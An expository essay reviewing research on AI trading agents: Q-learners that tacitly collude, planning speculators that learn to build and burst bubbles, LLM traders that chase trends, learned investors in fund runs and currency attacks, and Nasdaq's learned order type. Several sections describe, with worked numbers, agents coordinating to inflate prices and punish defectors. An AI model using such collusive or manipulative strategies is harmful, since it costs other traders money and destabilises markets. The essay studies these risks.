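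Firms can train in simulators instead, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) takes the same approach with pricing software, because Q-learning is too slow to learn in live use. But in these experiments the two speculators trained together. Two competing firms would train their agents separately, each against a simulated rival, and the agents would first meet in the real market. They might then have learned different ranges of normal price moves, and one agent might respond to the other's punishment as if it were ordinary trading. Over-pruning avoids this problem because it requires only a noisy training market, not a shared history.

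Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that such experiments carry over well to real markets because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, don't know whether they are in a laboratory. But an agent may follow the same policy in both places and still produce different results, because the real market contains other traders.

### Identical agents and better rivals

Both speculators in the main experiments use the same algorithm with the same settings. The March 2025 draft describes this sameness as helpful to collusion but not necessary. In the quiet market, pairs with learning rates anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1 still had an index between 0.3 and 0.8. In the noisy market, differences mattered much more:

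| Learning rates | First speculator's index | Second speculator's index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 and 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A slower and more accurate learner takes most of the extra profit from a careless one. This suggests over-pruning should not last, because somebody will build a better algorithm.

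Dou and colleagues argue that trading agents can end up alike without firms arranging it, partly because firms may build on the same underlying models or buy from the same supplier. They compare this to a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier without dealing with one another.

Their other reason is that if one speculator upgrades to a better algorithm, the other's strategy stops being profitable and it upgrades too, which leaves both with an index of 0.2 instead of 0.7 or 0.8. To test this, they let the agents learn which learning rates to use as well as which orders to place. The agents often settled on high rates, which made both worse learners and kept both profitable.

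The argument about shared suppliers is more convincing than the one about retaliation. Retaliation deters only speculators who already profit from the arrangement. A newcomer has no profit to lose and can gain from a better algorithm until the others catch up. Even existing firms may gain enough in the meantime to make the upgrade worthwhile, since the jump from 0.8 to 1.2 is large.

Newcomers also weaken collusion simply by increasing the number of speculators. The index fell as Dou and colleagues added more of them, although in the quiet market it began to fall only with the fourth. But the gain from colluding grows with the number of speculators. By the model's formulas, a cartel of two earns 12.5% more than two competitors, while a cartel of nine earns almost 2.8 times as much as nine competitors.

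## Informed traders that learn to build and burst bubbles

In the same team's next experiment, informed speculators can buy now and sell later at a higher price. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market where a few informed speculators trade alongside positive-feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to do so. When feedback trading was strong, the AI speculators learned to push the price away from the asset's value together and then sell to the traders who had followed them.

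### What a planning agent can work out

Goldstein, one of Dou's co-authors, calls the method in the first experiment reactive Q-learning, because the agent only reacts to past results. The new agents also have a planning module, which helps them predict how a trade will change the market later.

An example with invented numbers shows what the speculators can plan. An asset is worth $50 throughout. Arbitrageurs sell 10,000 shares for every dollar the price is above $50, so λ is again $0.0001 per share. Feedback traders buy 8,000 shares after each dollar the price rises and sell 8,000 after each dollar it falls. Two speculators can each hold up to 5,000 shares, and every order fills at the price it produces.

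| Round | Speculators together | Feedback traders | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 10,000 | Do nothing | $51.00 |
| 2 | Hold | Buy 8,000 | $51.80 |
| 3 | Hold | Buy 6,400 | $52.44 |
| 4 | Hold | Buy 5,120 | $52.95 |
| 5 | Sell 10,000 | Buy 4,096 | $52.36 |
| 6 | Do nothing | Sell 4,723 | $51.89 |
| 7 | Do nothing | Sell 3,779 | $51.51 |

Each speculator buys at $51.00, sells at $52.36 and earns $6,808. The price then drifts back to $50 as the feedback traders sell. They lose about $30,000 in all, more than half of which goes to the arbitrageurs, who sold to them at inflated prices.

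A reactive Q-learner would have trouble finding this plan. If it chooses at random between two options in each round, it follows all five steps once in 32 attempts, and both speculators do so together once in 1,024. If it also receives its reward only when it sells, the first success changes only its estimate for selling in round 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, its estimate for buying in round 1 does not change until the fifth success, and then by less than a millionth of a dollar. An agent that has worked out how feedback traders respond can add up the whole table before it buys any shares.

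### The price path

In Goldstein's account of the simulation, a bubble starts with a real rise in the asset's value. The speculators buy together, and the price overshoots the new value. They then unwind their positions, and the price falls back to that value. Neither speculators that trade competitively nor reactive Q-learners produce this pattern. The reverse can also happen, in a "negative bubble" where the speculators push the price below the asset's value and profit from the recovery.

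The real news probably helps. It prompts the feedback traders to buy before the speculators have spent anything, and because the speculators know the true value, they also know how far the price has risen above it.

Goldstein (2026) describes the end of the bubble as a "crash-like reversal" and says that prices become more volatile, but doesn't give a percentage. In the invented example, all of the price movement is excess volatility because the value never changed. In the simulation, some of the movement is a proper response to news, so how concerning the volatility is depends heavily on the size of the excess.

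### Why the plan should fall apart

According to Dou, coordinating on a bubble is harder than coordinating on small orders, for two reasons.

One is that the plan stops being in each speculator's interest once the bubble is large. In the example, each speculator earns $6,808 if both wait until round 5. Selling alone in round 3 earns a speculator only $4,700, but selling alone in round 4 earns it $7,260, while its partner, who sells a round later into a weaker market, gets $4,808. So both speculators would agree to the plan at the start and want to break it in round 4, which economists call time inconsistency. If each expects the other to break the plan, both sell in round 4, the price peaks at $52.44 instead of $52.95, and each earns $4,760. A smaller bubble can therefore survive without cooperation, but the larger one can't.

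The other obstacle is that a deviation is hard to punish if no large bubble forms. Suppose one speculator drops out in round 2. It now owns no shares, so its partner can't hurt it by moving the price. There is also no inflated price left for the two to compete over. The partner can only threaten to punish it in future bubbles.

The simulated speculators overcame both problems with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. Goldstein notes that sustaining a bubble takes something more complex than the simple price triggers of the first experiment. In the example, a compounded rule might check the price at several stages:

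- If the price in round 4 is $52.45 instead of $52.95, somebody has sold early. Both speculators sell in round 4 of the next bubble.
- If the price in round 2 is $51.30 instead of $51.80, somebody has dropped out. Both give up on this bubble and skip the next one.

The early seller gains $452 and then loses $2,048 in the next bubble, so breaking the plan is worthwhile only if it cares very little about the future. The threat is also believable, because each speculator would sell in round 4 without an agreement. As in the first experiment, the agents learn their rules by training together.

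Such rules depend on the speculators being able to detect an early sale from the price. An early sale of 5,000 shares lowers the price by 50 cents. If the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares, it typically moves the price by a dollar in a round, which makes the early sale hard to distinguish from noise trading. In the first experiment, price triggers worked only when noise trading was tiny compared with the speculators' own orders. Compounded triggers may well have the same limitation.

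### How strong the feedback has to be

The example illustrates the condition in Dou's summary that feedback trading must be strong. In the table, the five-round plan stays the same, and only the number of shares the feedback traders buy for each dollar of price increase changes.

| Shares bought per dollar of increase | Highest price | Each speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $51.25 | −$3,752 |
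| 5,000 | $51.88 | −$313 |
| 8,000 | $52.95 | +$6,808 |
| 9,000 | $53.44 | +$10,476 |

Below about 5,200 shares per dollar, the plan loses money because the speculators' selling pushes the price down by more than the feedback traders have pushed it up. An agent that learns from profit would abandon the plan, though a more gradual one might still make money when feedback is somewhat weaker.

The arbitrageurs matter as much as the feedback traders. If they had twice as much money and sold 20,000 shares per dollar of mispricing, λ would halve. The plan would then cost each speculator about $880, even with feedback traders who buy 8,000 shares per dollar.

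### Traders that have lived through bubbles

Experience might put a stop to bubbles, since chasing them is so expensive. *Once Burned, Twice Shy* (Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with a reinforcement learner in the ABIDES simulator.

Their scripted traders included 50 value traders, who see an approximation of the asset's true value, and 500 noise traders. Eight others followed trends with limit orders, and five "herding" traders followed trends with market orders. The herding traders created the bubbles, and the market was calm without them. To burst a bubble, the researchers barred the herding traders from trading after 12,000 seconds (three hours and 20 minutes), imitating a regulator stepping in. They counted a bubble when the short-term average price was above the long-term average and the price was at least 2% above the asset's true value.

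Once a minute, the learner could buy or sell a fixed quantity or do nothing, and its reward was its profit. Zhu and colleagues trained five versions, with bubbles in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training sessions, and tested each on 1,000 new sessions chosen to contain a bubble.

The version trained without bubbles learned to follow short-term trends, buying when buy orders outweighed sell orders and the price had been rising over the last hour. The version trained only on bubbles gave more weight to the last two or three hours and sold after a long rise. In one session that Zhu and colleagues examined closely, the price rose about 2.5% above its value when no learner was trading. The version trained without bubbles doubled that gap and lost heavily when the bubble burst, while the version trained on bubbles kept the gap under 1% and made a large profit.

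Over all the sessions the difference was smaller. Bubbles were 20% smaller and 26% shorter with the most experienced learner than with the least experienced. The most experienced learner's average profit was 99% of its starting cash, compared with 45% for the least experienced, though results varied widely between sessions. These averages compare learners with one another, not with a market that has none, so the claim that inexperienced learners amplify bubbles rests mainly on the single session. There is also some evidence against the claim, since more than a third of the sessions with each version, including the inexperienced one, ended up without a bubble, although the researchers had picked sessions that would contain one.

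Zhu and colleagues say the experienced learner behaves like a value trader, but this is a loose description because the learner never observes the value. It learned that long price rises reverse, which was true in its training because the researchers ended every bubble the same way. In a market where a long rise reflected good news, the same strategy would sell too early and hold the price down.

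They also suggest that booms and busts recur because the memory of a crash prevents new bubbles until it fades. They did not test whether the memory fades. The idea is plausible for an agent that keeps learning, because a long calm period would reward trend-following again.

The planning speculators and this experienced learner both know that a price that has run up will come back down, but the speculators use this knowledge to create bubbles, while the learner uses it to shrink them. Part of the reason is that the learner trades alone, in a fixed quantity, once a minute, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot build up a large position quickly. It can only respond to bubbles that others have started. Experience with bubbles therefore does not guarantee that a trader, or a group of traders, large enough to start one will behave well.

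### Language models that expect rises to continue

Bubbles can also form without manipulation if enough traders expect recent price changes to continue. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found this in markets where every trader was a large language model. These agents did not learn from reward during the experiment, but they carried notes on plans and lessons from one round to the next.

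The design comes from a 1988 experiment with people by Smith, Suchanek and Williams. Each of 20 agents starts with 100 units of cash and 4 shares, and trades for 20 rounds after three practice rounds. Cash earns 5% interest per round. A share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability, and the experimenters buy back every share for 14 at the end. A share's value is therefore 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 in every round, and the agents' instructions include this. In each round, agents submit orders and forecasts, and a single auction sets the price at which the most shares can trade.

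The average price across all the markets rose above 14 in the early rounds, peaked and fell back. The agents' forecasts help explain this. After the price rose 10% in one round, they raised their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by about 6 percentage points, although nothing about the dividends had changed. They traded on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. During bubbles, they also wrote more in their notes about following the trend and buying overpriced shares to sell to someone else.

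In effect, these agents are positive-feedback traders. Many are also speculators who hope to sell before the price falls, but they do not coordinate their selling. The rules do little to restrain them. Agents cannot sell shares they don't own, so once an agent that thinks the price is too high has sold its four shares, it can do nothing more to bring the price down. There are no arbitrageurs, and the market starts with 25 units of cash per share, although each share is worth only 14.

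Bubble size depended mostly on the language model. The table gives the typical distance between the price and 14 (the root mean squared error) when all 20 agents ran on the same model.

| Language model | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
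| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |

Newer models often did better, as with Llama and Gemini, but the newer of the two Claude models did worse. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Ouyang and Sui expect such behavior to change as models do. When they put two models in one market, with 12 agents each, mispricing was often between the levels the two models produced alone, but in some pairings it stayed close to the worse model's level.

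Ouyang and Sui also changed the size of the bubbles by changing the agents' instructions. The average price was 16.96 with the ordinary instructions. It rose to 22.28 when they told the agents to chase trends, and fell to 14.73, removing three quarters of the overpricing, when they told them not to extrapolate from past prices. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require instructions like these in commercial trading systems. This would cost little, but a firm that profits from riding bubbles would have a reason to word its instructions differently, and the experiment gave every agent in the market the same ones.

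Ouyang and Sui stress how closely their agents resemble human investors, while *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) argues the opposite. The spread in the table suggests that both can be right, depending on the language model.

None of these experiments put planning speculators in a market with language models that extrapolate. That would be a natural next step, because the language models would supply the strong feedback the speculators need.

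### Do the results carry over to real markets?

Goldstein's argument that AI agents can't tell a laboratory from a real market is about external validity, or whether experimental results hold outside the experiment. In the slides, Goldstein claims only that such experiments are "less subject to external validity concerns".

The point about the agent itself is correct for a Q-learning agent, whose table has no entry for being in an experiment. It is weaker for language models. Ouyang and Sui note that the models' training text includes accounts of the 1988 experiment, so an agent might produce a bubble because that text describes bubbles in this setting. They argue that simple imitation is less likely because the models differ widely and the bubbles change with instructions, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

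The larger problem is that the bubbles' profitability depends mostly on the other traders in the market. The learning speculators in the planning experiment trade against feedback traders and arbitrageurs that the researchers had to invent, whereas a laboratory experiment with human traders has real people on both sides of each trade. In the example, lowering the feedback traders' response from 8,000 shares per dollar to 5,000 turns the same speculators' profit of $6,808 into a loss.

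Real traders on the other side would also have reasons to change their behavior. The feedback traders lose $30,000 in each bubble, so some would run out of money or give up. The arbitrageurs earn about $16,400, which should attract more of them, and as we saw, doubling the arbitrageurs' money makes the plan unprofitable. But new trend-followers may keep arriving, and arbitrageurs often can't raise money quickly. So the conditions for a learned bubble could exist for a while in some markets, perhaps in a thinly traded share with many enthusiastic buyers, even if they don't exist in most.

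Zhu and colleagues provide direct evidence that the simulated market shapes the strategy an agent learns, which it may then carry unchanged to the exchange. Their five learners had the same algorithm, inputs and reward, and differed only in the share of training sessions with bubbles. That difference was enough to turn a trend-follower into a trader that bets against trends.

The planning experiment shows that speculators can learn to coordinate on a bubble without communicating. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) accordingly presents such coordination as something AI speculators could do.

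To learn more about real markets, researchers could estimate the strength of feedback trading from real prices and orders, and check whether it is near the level at which the simulated bubbles appear. They could also train the speculators in one simulated market and test them in others where the arbitrageurs have more money or the feedback traders learn from their losses.

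## Investors that learn when to withdraw their money

A speculator in a bubble gains by selling before the others do. Investors in a fund or a bank can gain by withdrawing first even without a bubble, because each withdrawal can leave less for those who stay. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that an action becomes more attractive as more people take it. Ordinary trading usually works the other way. In Kyle's market, a speculator who expects a rival to buy should buy less, because the rival's order will raise the price.

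The standard example is a bank run. Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but the bank has lent most of it out for longer. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) starts from Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model, in which this mismatch creates two self-sustaining outcomes. Depositors have no reason to leave if they expect the others to stay, but if they expect a run, they do best to withdraw too.

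### A fund that must sell to pay its investors

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper from the European Central Bank, gave AI agents a mutual fund version of this problem. The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty of them never act. The other 30 choose between redeeming their share for $1 now and staying until the fund's investments pay out. To raise $1 quickly, the fund has to sell assets worth $1.25. If W of the others redeem, an investor who stays receives:

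payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how well the investments are doing. The fraction is how much of each remaining share is left after the forced sales. Redeeming pays $1, and the table gives the payoff from staying.

| Investments (θ) | No others redeem | 10 redeem | 20 redeem | All 29 redeem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.45) | $0.90 | $0.84 | $0.75 | $0.59 |
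| Middling (0.60) | $1.20 | $1.13 | $1.00 | $0.79 |
| Strong (0.80) | $1.60 | $1.50 | $1.33 | $1.05 |

An investor's best choice depends on θ, the strength of the fund's investments. Whatever the others do, it is best to redeem when θ is below 0.50 and to stay when θ is above about 0.76. Between those values, the best choice depends on how many others redeem. At 0.60, an investor should stay if fewer than 20 others redeem and leave if more do, so everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both stable outcomes. Each investor gets $1.20 if all stay and $1 if all redeem. Anand and colleagues measure the fund's fragility by how many investors redeem when θ is above 0.50, since those redemptions destroy value.

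Theory makes a sharper prediction if each investor sees a slightly different estimate of θ, a setting economists call a global game. Each investor should then redeem if their estimate is below a cutoff, about 0.57 by the paper's formula.

A run affects volatility through forced sales. As in earlier examples, assume λ is $0.0001 per share and the fund owns a stock trading at $50. If 30 investors with $50,000 each redeem, the fund has to raise $1.5 million. It sells about 31,000 shares, which pushes the price down by about $3.10, or 6%. Other funds that own the stock also lose value, which may lead their investors to redeem. The experiment leaves this step out, because its fund always pays the same 25% extra and there is no market price. It measures only redemptions, so any conclusion about prices is an inference.

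### Q-learning investors

The Q-learning investors had no access to the payoff formula. Each one observed θ, chose an action, observed its own payoff and updated its estimate for that action, with a learning rate of 0.1. Anand and colleagues trained 30 of them together for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times.

When the investors observed θ exactly, they all switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.56. Staying becomes the better choice at this point for someone who thinks each of the other investors is equally likely to redeem or stay. The investors held no such belief, but early in training the others were in fact choosing at random. In the range where theory allows two outcomes, the investors always settled on the same one.

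Anand and colleagues then added default risk. The fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave as before. Instead, the Q-learning investors kept redeeming at values of θ well above 0.76, where staying is the better choice even if everyone else leaves.

The investors also redeemed too much when their estimates of θ were noisy, though less severely. Those with low estimates left, which reduced the payoff of those who stayed. The run was lasting but partial, because differences in what the investors saw kept them from all leaving together.

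With default risk and accurate estimates of θ, the Q-learning investors redeemed at almost every θ, even when the fund held assets that were easier to sell. Without default risk, such assets should make runs less frequent. By the paper's formula, cutting the extra cost of a forced sale from 35% to 5% lowers the cutoff from about 0.61 to 0.51.

### What an investor who leaves stops seeing

The learning rule causes this. If θ = 0.80 and everyone stays, staying pays $2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an average of $1.60. Each default multiplies an investor's estimate of that average by 0.9, so five defaults in a row take it from $1.60 to $0.94, below the certain $1 from redeeming. The chance of such a run is about one in 3,000, so it will almost surely happen at some point in a long training.

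From then on the investor redeems. Like Dou and colleagues' over-pruning speculators, it no longer sees the results that would correct its estimate, here the four rounds in five when the fund pays out. By the end of training it tries staying only about once in 300 rounds. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, a term Denrell and March coined in 2001 after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids even cold ones. Over-pruning raised the speculators' profits, but the fund's investors only hurt themselves by redeeming.

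Complementarity makes the problem spread, because staying is worth less once others have left. A default hits everyone who stayed, so their estimates fall together. Once 15 of the others have left, four defaults in a row are enough to drive out an investor who started from the correct estimate. Once all 29 others have left, staying is worth only $1.05 on average, and one default is enough. An investor who then tries staying and gets paid receives $1.31 instead of $2. This raises its estimate from $0.94 to $0.98, which is still too low to bring it back.

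Other experiments in the paper support this account. When a defaulting fund paid back 75 cents instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, investors switched from redeeming to staying about 20 percentage points of θ earlier. In the example, it would now take 12 defaults in a row to drive an investor out. Letting the fund run out of cash, which made redemption risky too, increased redemptions because investors who stayed lost more from a run than those who joined it.

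Slower learning also helped. At θ = 0.80, investors at every learning rate first learned to stay. The fast learners later drifted back to redeeming, while the slowest hardly redeemed at all. Anand and colleagues say slow learning only postpones the run, but the delay can be very long. While everyone stays, an investor with a learning rate of 0.1 leaves only after their estimate falls about three standard deviations below its average. With a rate of 0.01, the estimate must fall more than ten standard deviations, which would practically never happen.

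A more basic limitation, as with over-pruning, is that a real investor can learn from more than its own choices. Funds publish their returns, so an investor who has redeemed can still look up what staying would have paid. In the example, such an investor would return after two good rounds in a row. The finding of excess redemptions therefore applies mainly to agents that learn only from their own payoffs.

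### Language-model investors

Anand and colleagues ran the same game with 30 copies of DeepSeek R1 as the investors. DeepSeek R1 is a language model that reasons in writing before it answers. Each copy received the same instructions, including the payoff formula, and decided once, without training. The researchers repeated this three times and used another language model to sort the written reasoning by what each investor expected the others to do.

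These investors also redeemed when θ was below 0.50 and stayed when it was above 0.76, but they split in between. At 0.55, those that expected the others to stay also stayed. The rest redeemed because they expected a run, assumed each of the others was equally likely to stay or redeem, or considered only the worst case. Their arithmetic was correct; at 0.60, for instance, they put the tipping point at 20 redemptions. They disagreed because the instructions gave them no guidance on what to expect of the others.

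Default risk barely affected the language models because they calculated the average payoff and compared it with $1. Noisy estimates of θ made the Q-learning investors run more but brought the language models into agreement. At θ = 0.55, all 30 assumed in their reasoning that everyone would follow a cutoff, and 16 redeemed because of the estimates they had received. Redemptions closely matched the theory.

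Anand and colleagues argue that the earlier disagreement shows the models were not reciting solutions from their training text. It is harder to apply this argument to the agreement under noise, because some of the models identified the problem as a global game, a textbook topic with a known answer. An agent's ability to recognize the game is also limited reassurance about how it would behave in a real run, where it wouldn't be given a description of the payoffs.

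When the researchers removed every mention of funds and redemptions from the instructions and called the choices A and B, the models coordinated on staying invested more often. Anand and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes language models more cautious about money.

In an interview for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Kazinnik described a trade-off in which language models give more stability and Q-learning gives more coordination. The comparison isn't quite fair to Q-learning, though, because the language models read the payoffs and the probability of default in their instructions, while the Q-learning investors had to discover both. That difference in information explains part of the gap. A language model that saw only its own past payoffs might also learn to avoid choices that had turned out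 badly. The language-model results also come from a single model, and bubble sizes in Ouyang and Sui's experiment varied enormously from one model to another.

### Speculators attacking a currency

A run on a currency has the same structure. When a government promises to keep its exchange rate fixed, one speculator selling the currency may not be able to force it to break that promise, but several selling together can. Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, studied two Q-learning speculators in this situation.

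Attacking costs a speculator 18, and not attacking pays nothing. If both attack, each earns θ − 18, where θ is now the pressure on the currency, as long as θ is above zero. With θ at 60, two attackers earn 42 each. A speculator who attacks alone loses 18 unless θ is at least 100. If each thinks the other is equally likely to attack or not, attacking is worthwhile when θ is above 36.

In the main experiments, θ changed every round, with a mean and standard deviation of 50, and each speculator saw only a noisy signal of it. Yang ran 1,000 training sessions for each setting and recorded the threshold signal above which speculators attacked. A lower threshold means more attacks. The results for people come from a laboratory experiment by Szkup and Trevino (2020).

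| Noise in the signal | Rational theory | People | Q-learning, rate 0.01 | Q-learning, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 22 | 35 | 41 |
| 1 | 36 | 28 | 36 | 42 |
| 10 | 28 | 40 | 34 | 51 |
| 20 | 18 | 36 | 27 | 63 |

With the slower learning rate, which Yang treats as the standard case, the Q-learning speculators attacked less often than people when signals were accurate and more often when they were noisy. The thresholds imply that with no noise, a Q-learner attacks in about 62% of rounds and a person in 71%. At the highest noise level, a Q-learner attacks in 67% and a person in 60%.

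Yang emphasizes the noisy case and warns that AI speculators may make crises more likely when the state of the economy is uncertain. But with a learning rate of 0.1, which Anand and colleagues used, the Q-learners attacked less often than people at every noise level. In January 2025 slides discussing the work of Dou and colleagues, Yang cited the same study as evidence that Q-learners attack less often and so avoid crises. Which summary holds depends on the learning rate and on whether the Q-learners are compared with people or with theory.

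The learning rate matters for the same reason as in the fund. Attacking is risky, while holding back always pays zero. If an attack is worth 12 on average, a fast learner stops attacking after five failures in a row, and a slow learner after 51.

Too much learned caution causes a run in the fund game, where the safe choice is to redeem, but prevents an attack in the currency market game, where the safe choice is to do nothing. Predicting whether agents like these will destabilize a market therefore requires knowing which action has the certain payoff.

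Yang also claims that the speculators mistake irrelevant noise for information. In one test, both saw the same random number, unrelated to θ, and learned to attack regardless of its value. That looks like the right response, because without information about θ, two speculators who always attack earn about 36 per round on average, and neither could do better by holding back. Better evidence comes from a test in which each saw a different random number, and some learned to attack when theirs was low and hold back when it was high.

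### Shared data and shared learning rules

Regulators often worry that AI traders will act alike because they use the same data. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this concern in November 2026 about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. He also warned that AI agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond.

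The experiments suggest that shared data is only part of the problem. The language-model investors split over whether to withdraw, even though they were copies of one model with identical instructions. The Q-learning investors kept separate estimates and could not communicate, yet they withdrew together because they had the same learning rule and suffered the same defaults.

Sharing information can even reduce runs. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) finds that when a bank has two depositors, making their information more alike can eliminate the worst outcome, in which the most people run. In Yang's experiments, giving both speculators the same signal at the highest noise level raised their threshold from 27 to 32, so they attacked less, though the threshold varied about twice as much between sessions. In an earlier experiment by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, people who shared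 a signal instead attacked more often and more predictably.

The effect on volatility depends on how sharply withdrawals respond to news. In the fund without default risk, when θ rises from 0.55 to 0.57, the Q-learning investors go from all redeeming to none redeeming, so a small piece of news determines whether the fund sells enough to move the price by $3.10. At both values of θ, some language-model investors redeem and others don't, so forced sales would vary less with the news, but their size would be harder to predict. With default risk, the Q-learning investors redeem in almost any conditions. This would probably cause one large price fall that the news doesn't justify, followed by little further response because the money has already left.

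Real investors will use a mixture of methods, a case Anand and colleagues leave for later work. They recommend that regulators collect data on which kinds of AI investors use and how firms trained them, since a stress test that treats all AI alike would miss these differences.

Crosman (2026) reports in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that AI agents will empty bank accounts any time soon. Inertia protects banks because many depositors never compare rates or read the news, so they don't join a run. That protection would be much weaker if those depositors let an agent that checks every day decide when to withdraw.

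## Learned trading on live markets and the Bank of England's response

Trading firms rarely disclose whether their trading programs learned their strategies or follow fixed rules. US exchanges disclose more because they have to ask the SEC to approve changes to their rules. In September 2023 the SEC approved a Nasdaq order type in which a reinforcement learner decides how long investors' orders wait before they can trade. Nasdaq (2023) called it the first exchange order type to run on AI.

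### Nasdaq's learned holding time

The Midpoint Extended Life Order, or M-ELO, is an order type that Nasdaq introduced in 2018 for investors who care more about price than speed. Other traders can't see it. It trades halfway between the best bid and the best ask, originally only with other M-ELOs, and only after a minimum wait called the holding period. The wait protects investors from adverse selection by faster traders who can tell that the price is about to move, a risk that market makers also face.

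The first holding period was half a second. Nasdaq cut it to 10 milliseconds (a hundredth of a second) in 2020, after customers said they were missing good trades. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2023), the order approving the learned version, Nasdaq describes the trade-off in setting the holding period with two measures. The fill rate is the share of orders that trade. The mark-out is how far the price moves after a trade, and a large mark-out suggests that the investor dealt with someone who saw the move coming. A longer wait tends to improve mark-outs but lower fill rates.

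The agent sets the wait separately for each share, every 30 seconds. It uses 142 inputs, such as the spread and how much the best quotes have varied. It can keep the wait unchanged or raise or lower it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds, within a range of 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds. It earns reward when fill rates are higher or mark-outs are lower than in a simulated history of the same orders. Nasdaq trained it on a simulated order book built from data for early 2022, using 380 of the 6,257 shares in which investors could place these orders. The agent learned to lengthen the wait when quotes became more variable and shorten it when trades grew larger.

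At that pace, it would need two and a half minutes to go from the shortest wait to the longest, whereas the E-mini fell 1.7% in 15 seconds on 6 May 2010. During sudden moves, Nasdaq therefore replaces the learned agent with a scripted rule. Whenever the best quotes change, the system measures the mid price's range over the last three seconds. If the range exceeds a threshold, the system sets the wait to 12 milliseconds for the next three quarters of a second. In Nasdaq's example, the range is 5 cents and the threshold is 3 cents. Nasdaq recalculates the threshold daily, choosing the level that would have triggered the rule for about 1% of the previous day.

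Nasdaq reported an average improvement of 31.7% over the fixed 10-millisecond wait. It got this figure by adding a 20.3% rise in fill rates to an 11.4% reduction in mark-outs, but the sum of percentage changes in two different quantities has no clear meaning. Both results come from a simulation. Some of the gain in fill rates may come simply from waiting less, since the learned wait never exceeds 2.5 milliseconds in normal conditions. Nasdaq reasonably argued that a shorter fixed wait would leave orders exposed when prices are volatile. But comparing the learned wait with a script that waits briefly in calm markets and longer when spreads widen would be a harder test of what learning adds.

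Nasdaq retrains the agent every week outside trading hours and deploys the new version only if it performs better. The exchange needs the SEC's approval to change the inputs, the range or the step size, but not to change how much weight the agent gives each input. Outsiders can read a technical paper and the list of inputs. Nasdaq also promised to publish monthly fill rates and mark-outs, as well as how often the waits change, and to warn traders before deploying a version that it expects to change fill rates or mark-outs by 10% or more. It keeps a copy of each model, but only the SEC can ask to see them. An investor can therefore check whether the order type performs as promised, but can't find out why the agent lengthened the wait on a particular afternoon.

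This agent never buys or sells, so it can't start a spiral of buying and rising prices. It affects liquidity by deciding when hidden orders may be matched. The retraining loop still applies, because each week's data come from a market in which the agent's own waits influenced who used the order and when they traded. A version that looks better on last week's data might therefore do worse once traders respond to it. The published statistics describe the investors who use the order and don't show whether it makes the share's price steadier for everyone else.

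### How much learned trading there is

Most of the learning in real trading systems seems to be of a simpler kind. A survey by the Dutch regulator AFM, cited in Hall's *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), found that firms trading with their own money used machine learning widely, but mostly to fit linear and logistic regressions to data such as order book balance and recent price trends. This is close to the forecaster that retrains on prices it has moved. Most of the firms thought reinforcement learning might be promising in future. Hall, a former trader who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, also understood that firms used deep neural networks to look for trading signals, then built those signals into ordinary, more predictable programs.

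The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms' conduct, published a survey on AI in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that answered in full used AI agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within set limits at 46% of the firms and had conditional autonomy at 22%, but only 2% gave agents broad autonomy. These figures cover all of a firm's business, from customer service to compliance, not just trading. Fewer than one firm in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades by itself. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and their answers were self-reported.

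The survey may still understate learned trading. A firm that retrains a regression every night might not think of it as an "AI agent", even though the model's orders can affect the data it is later trained on, as they can in reinforcement learning.

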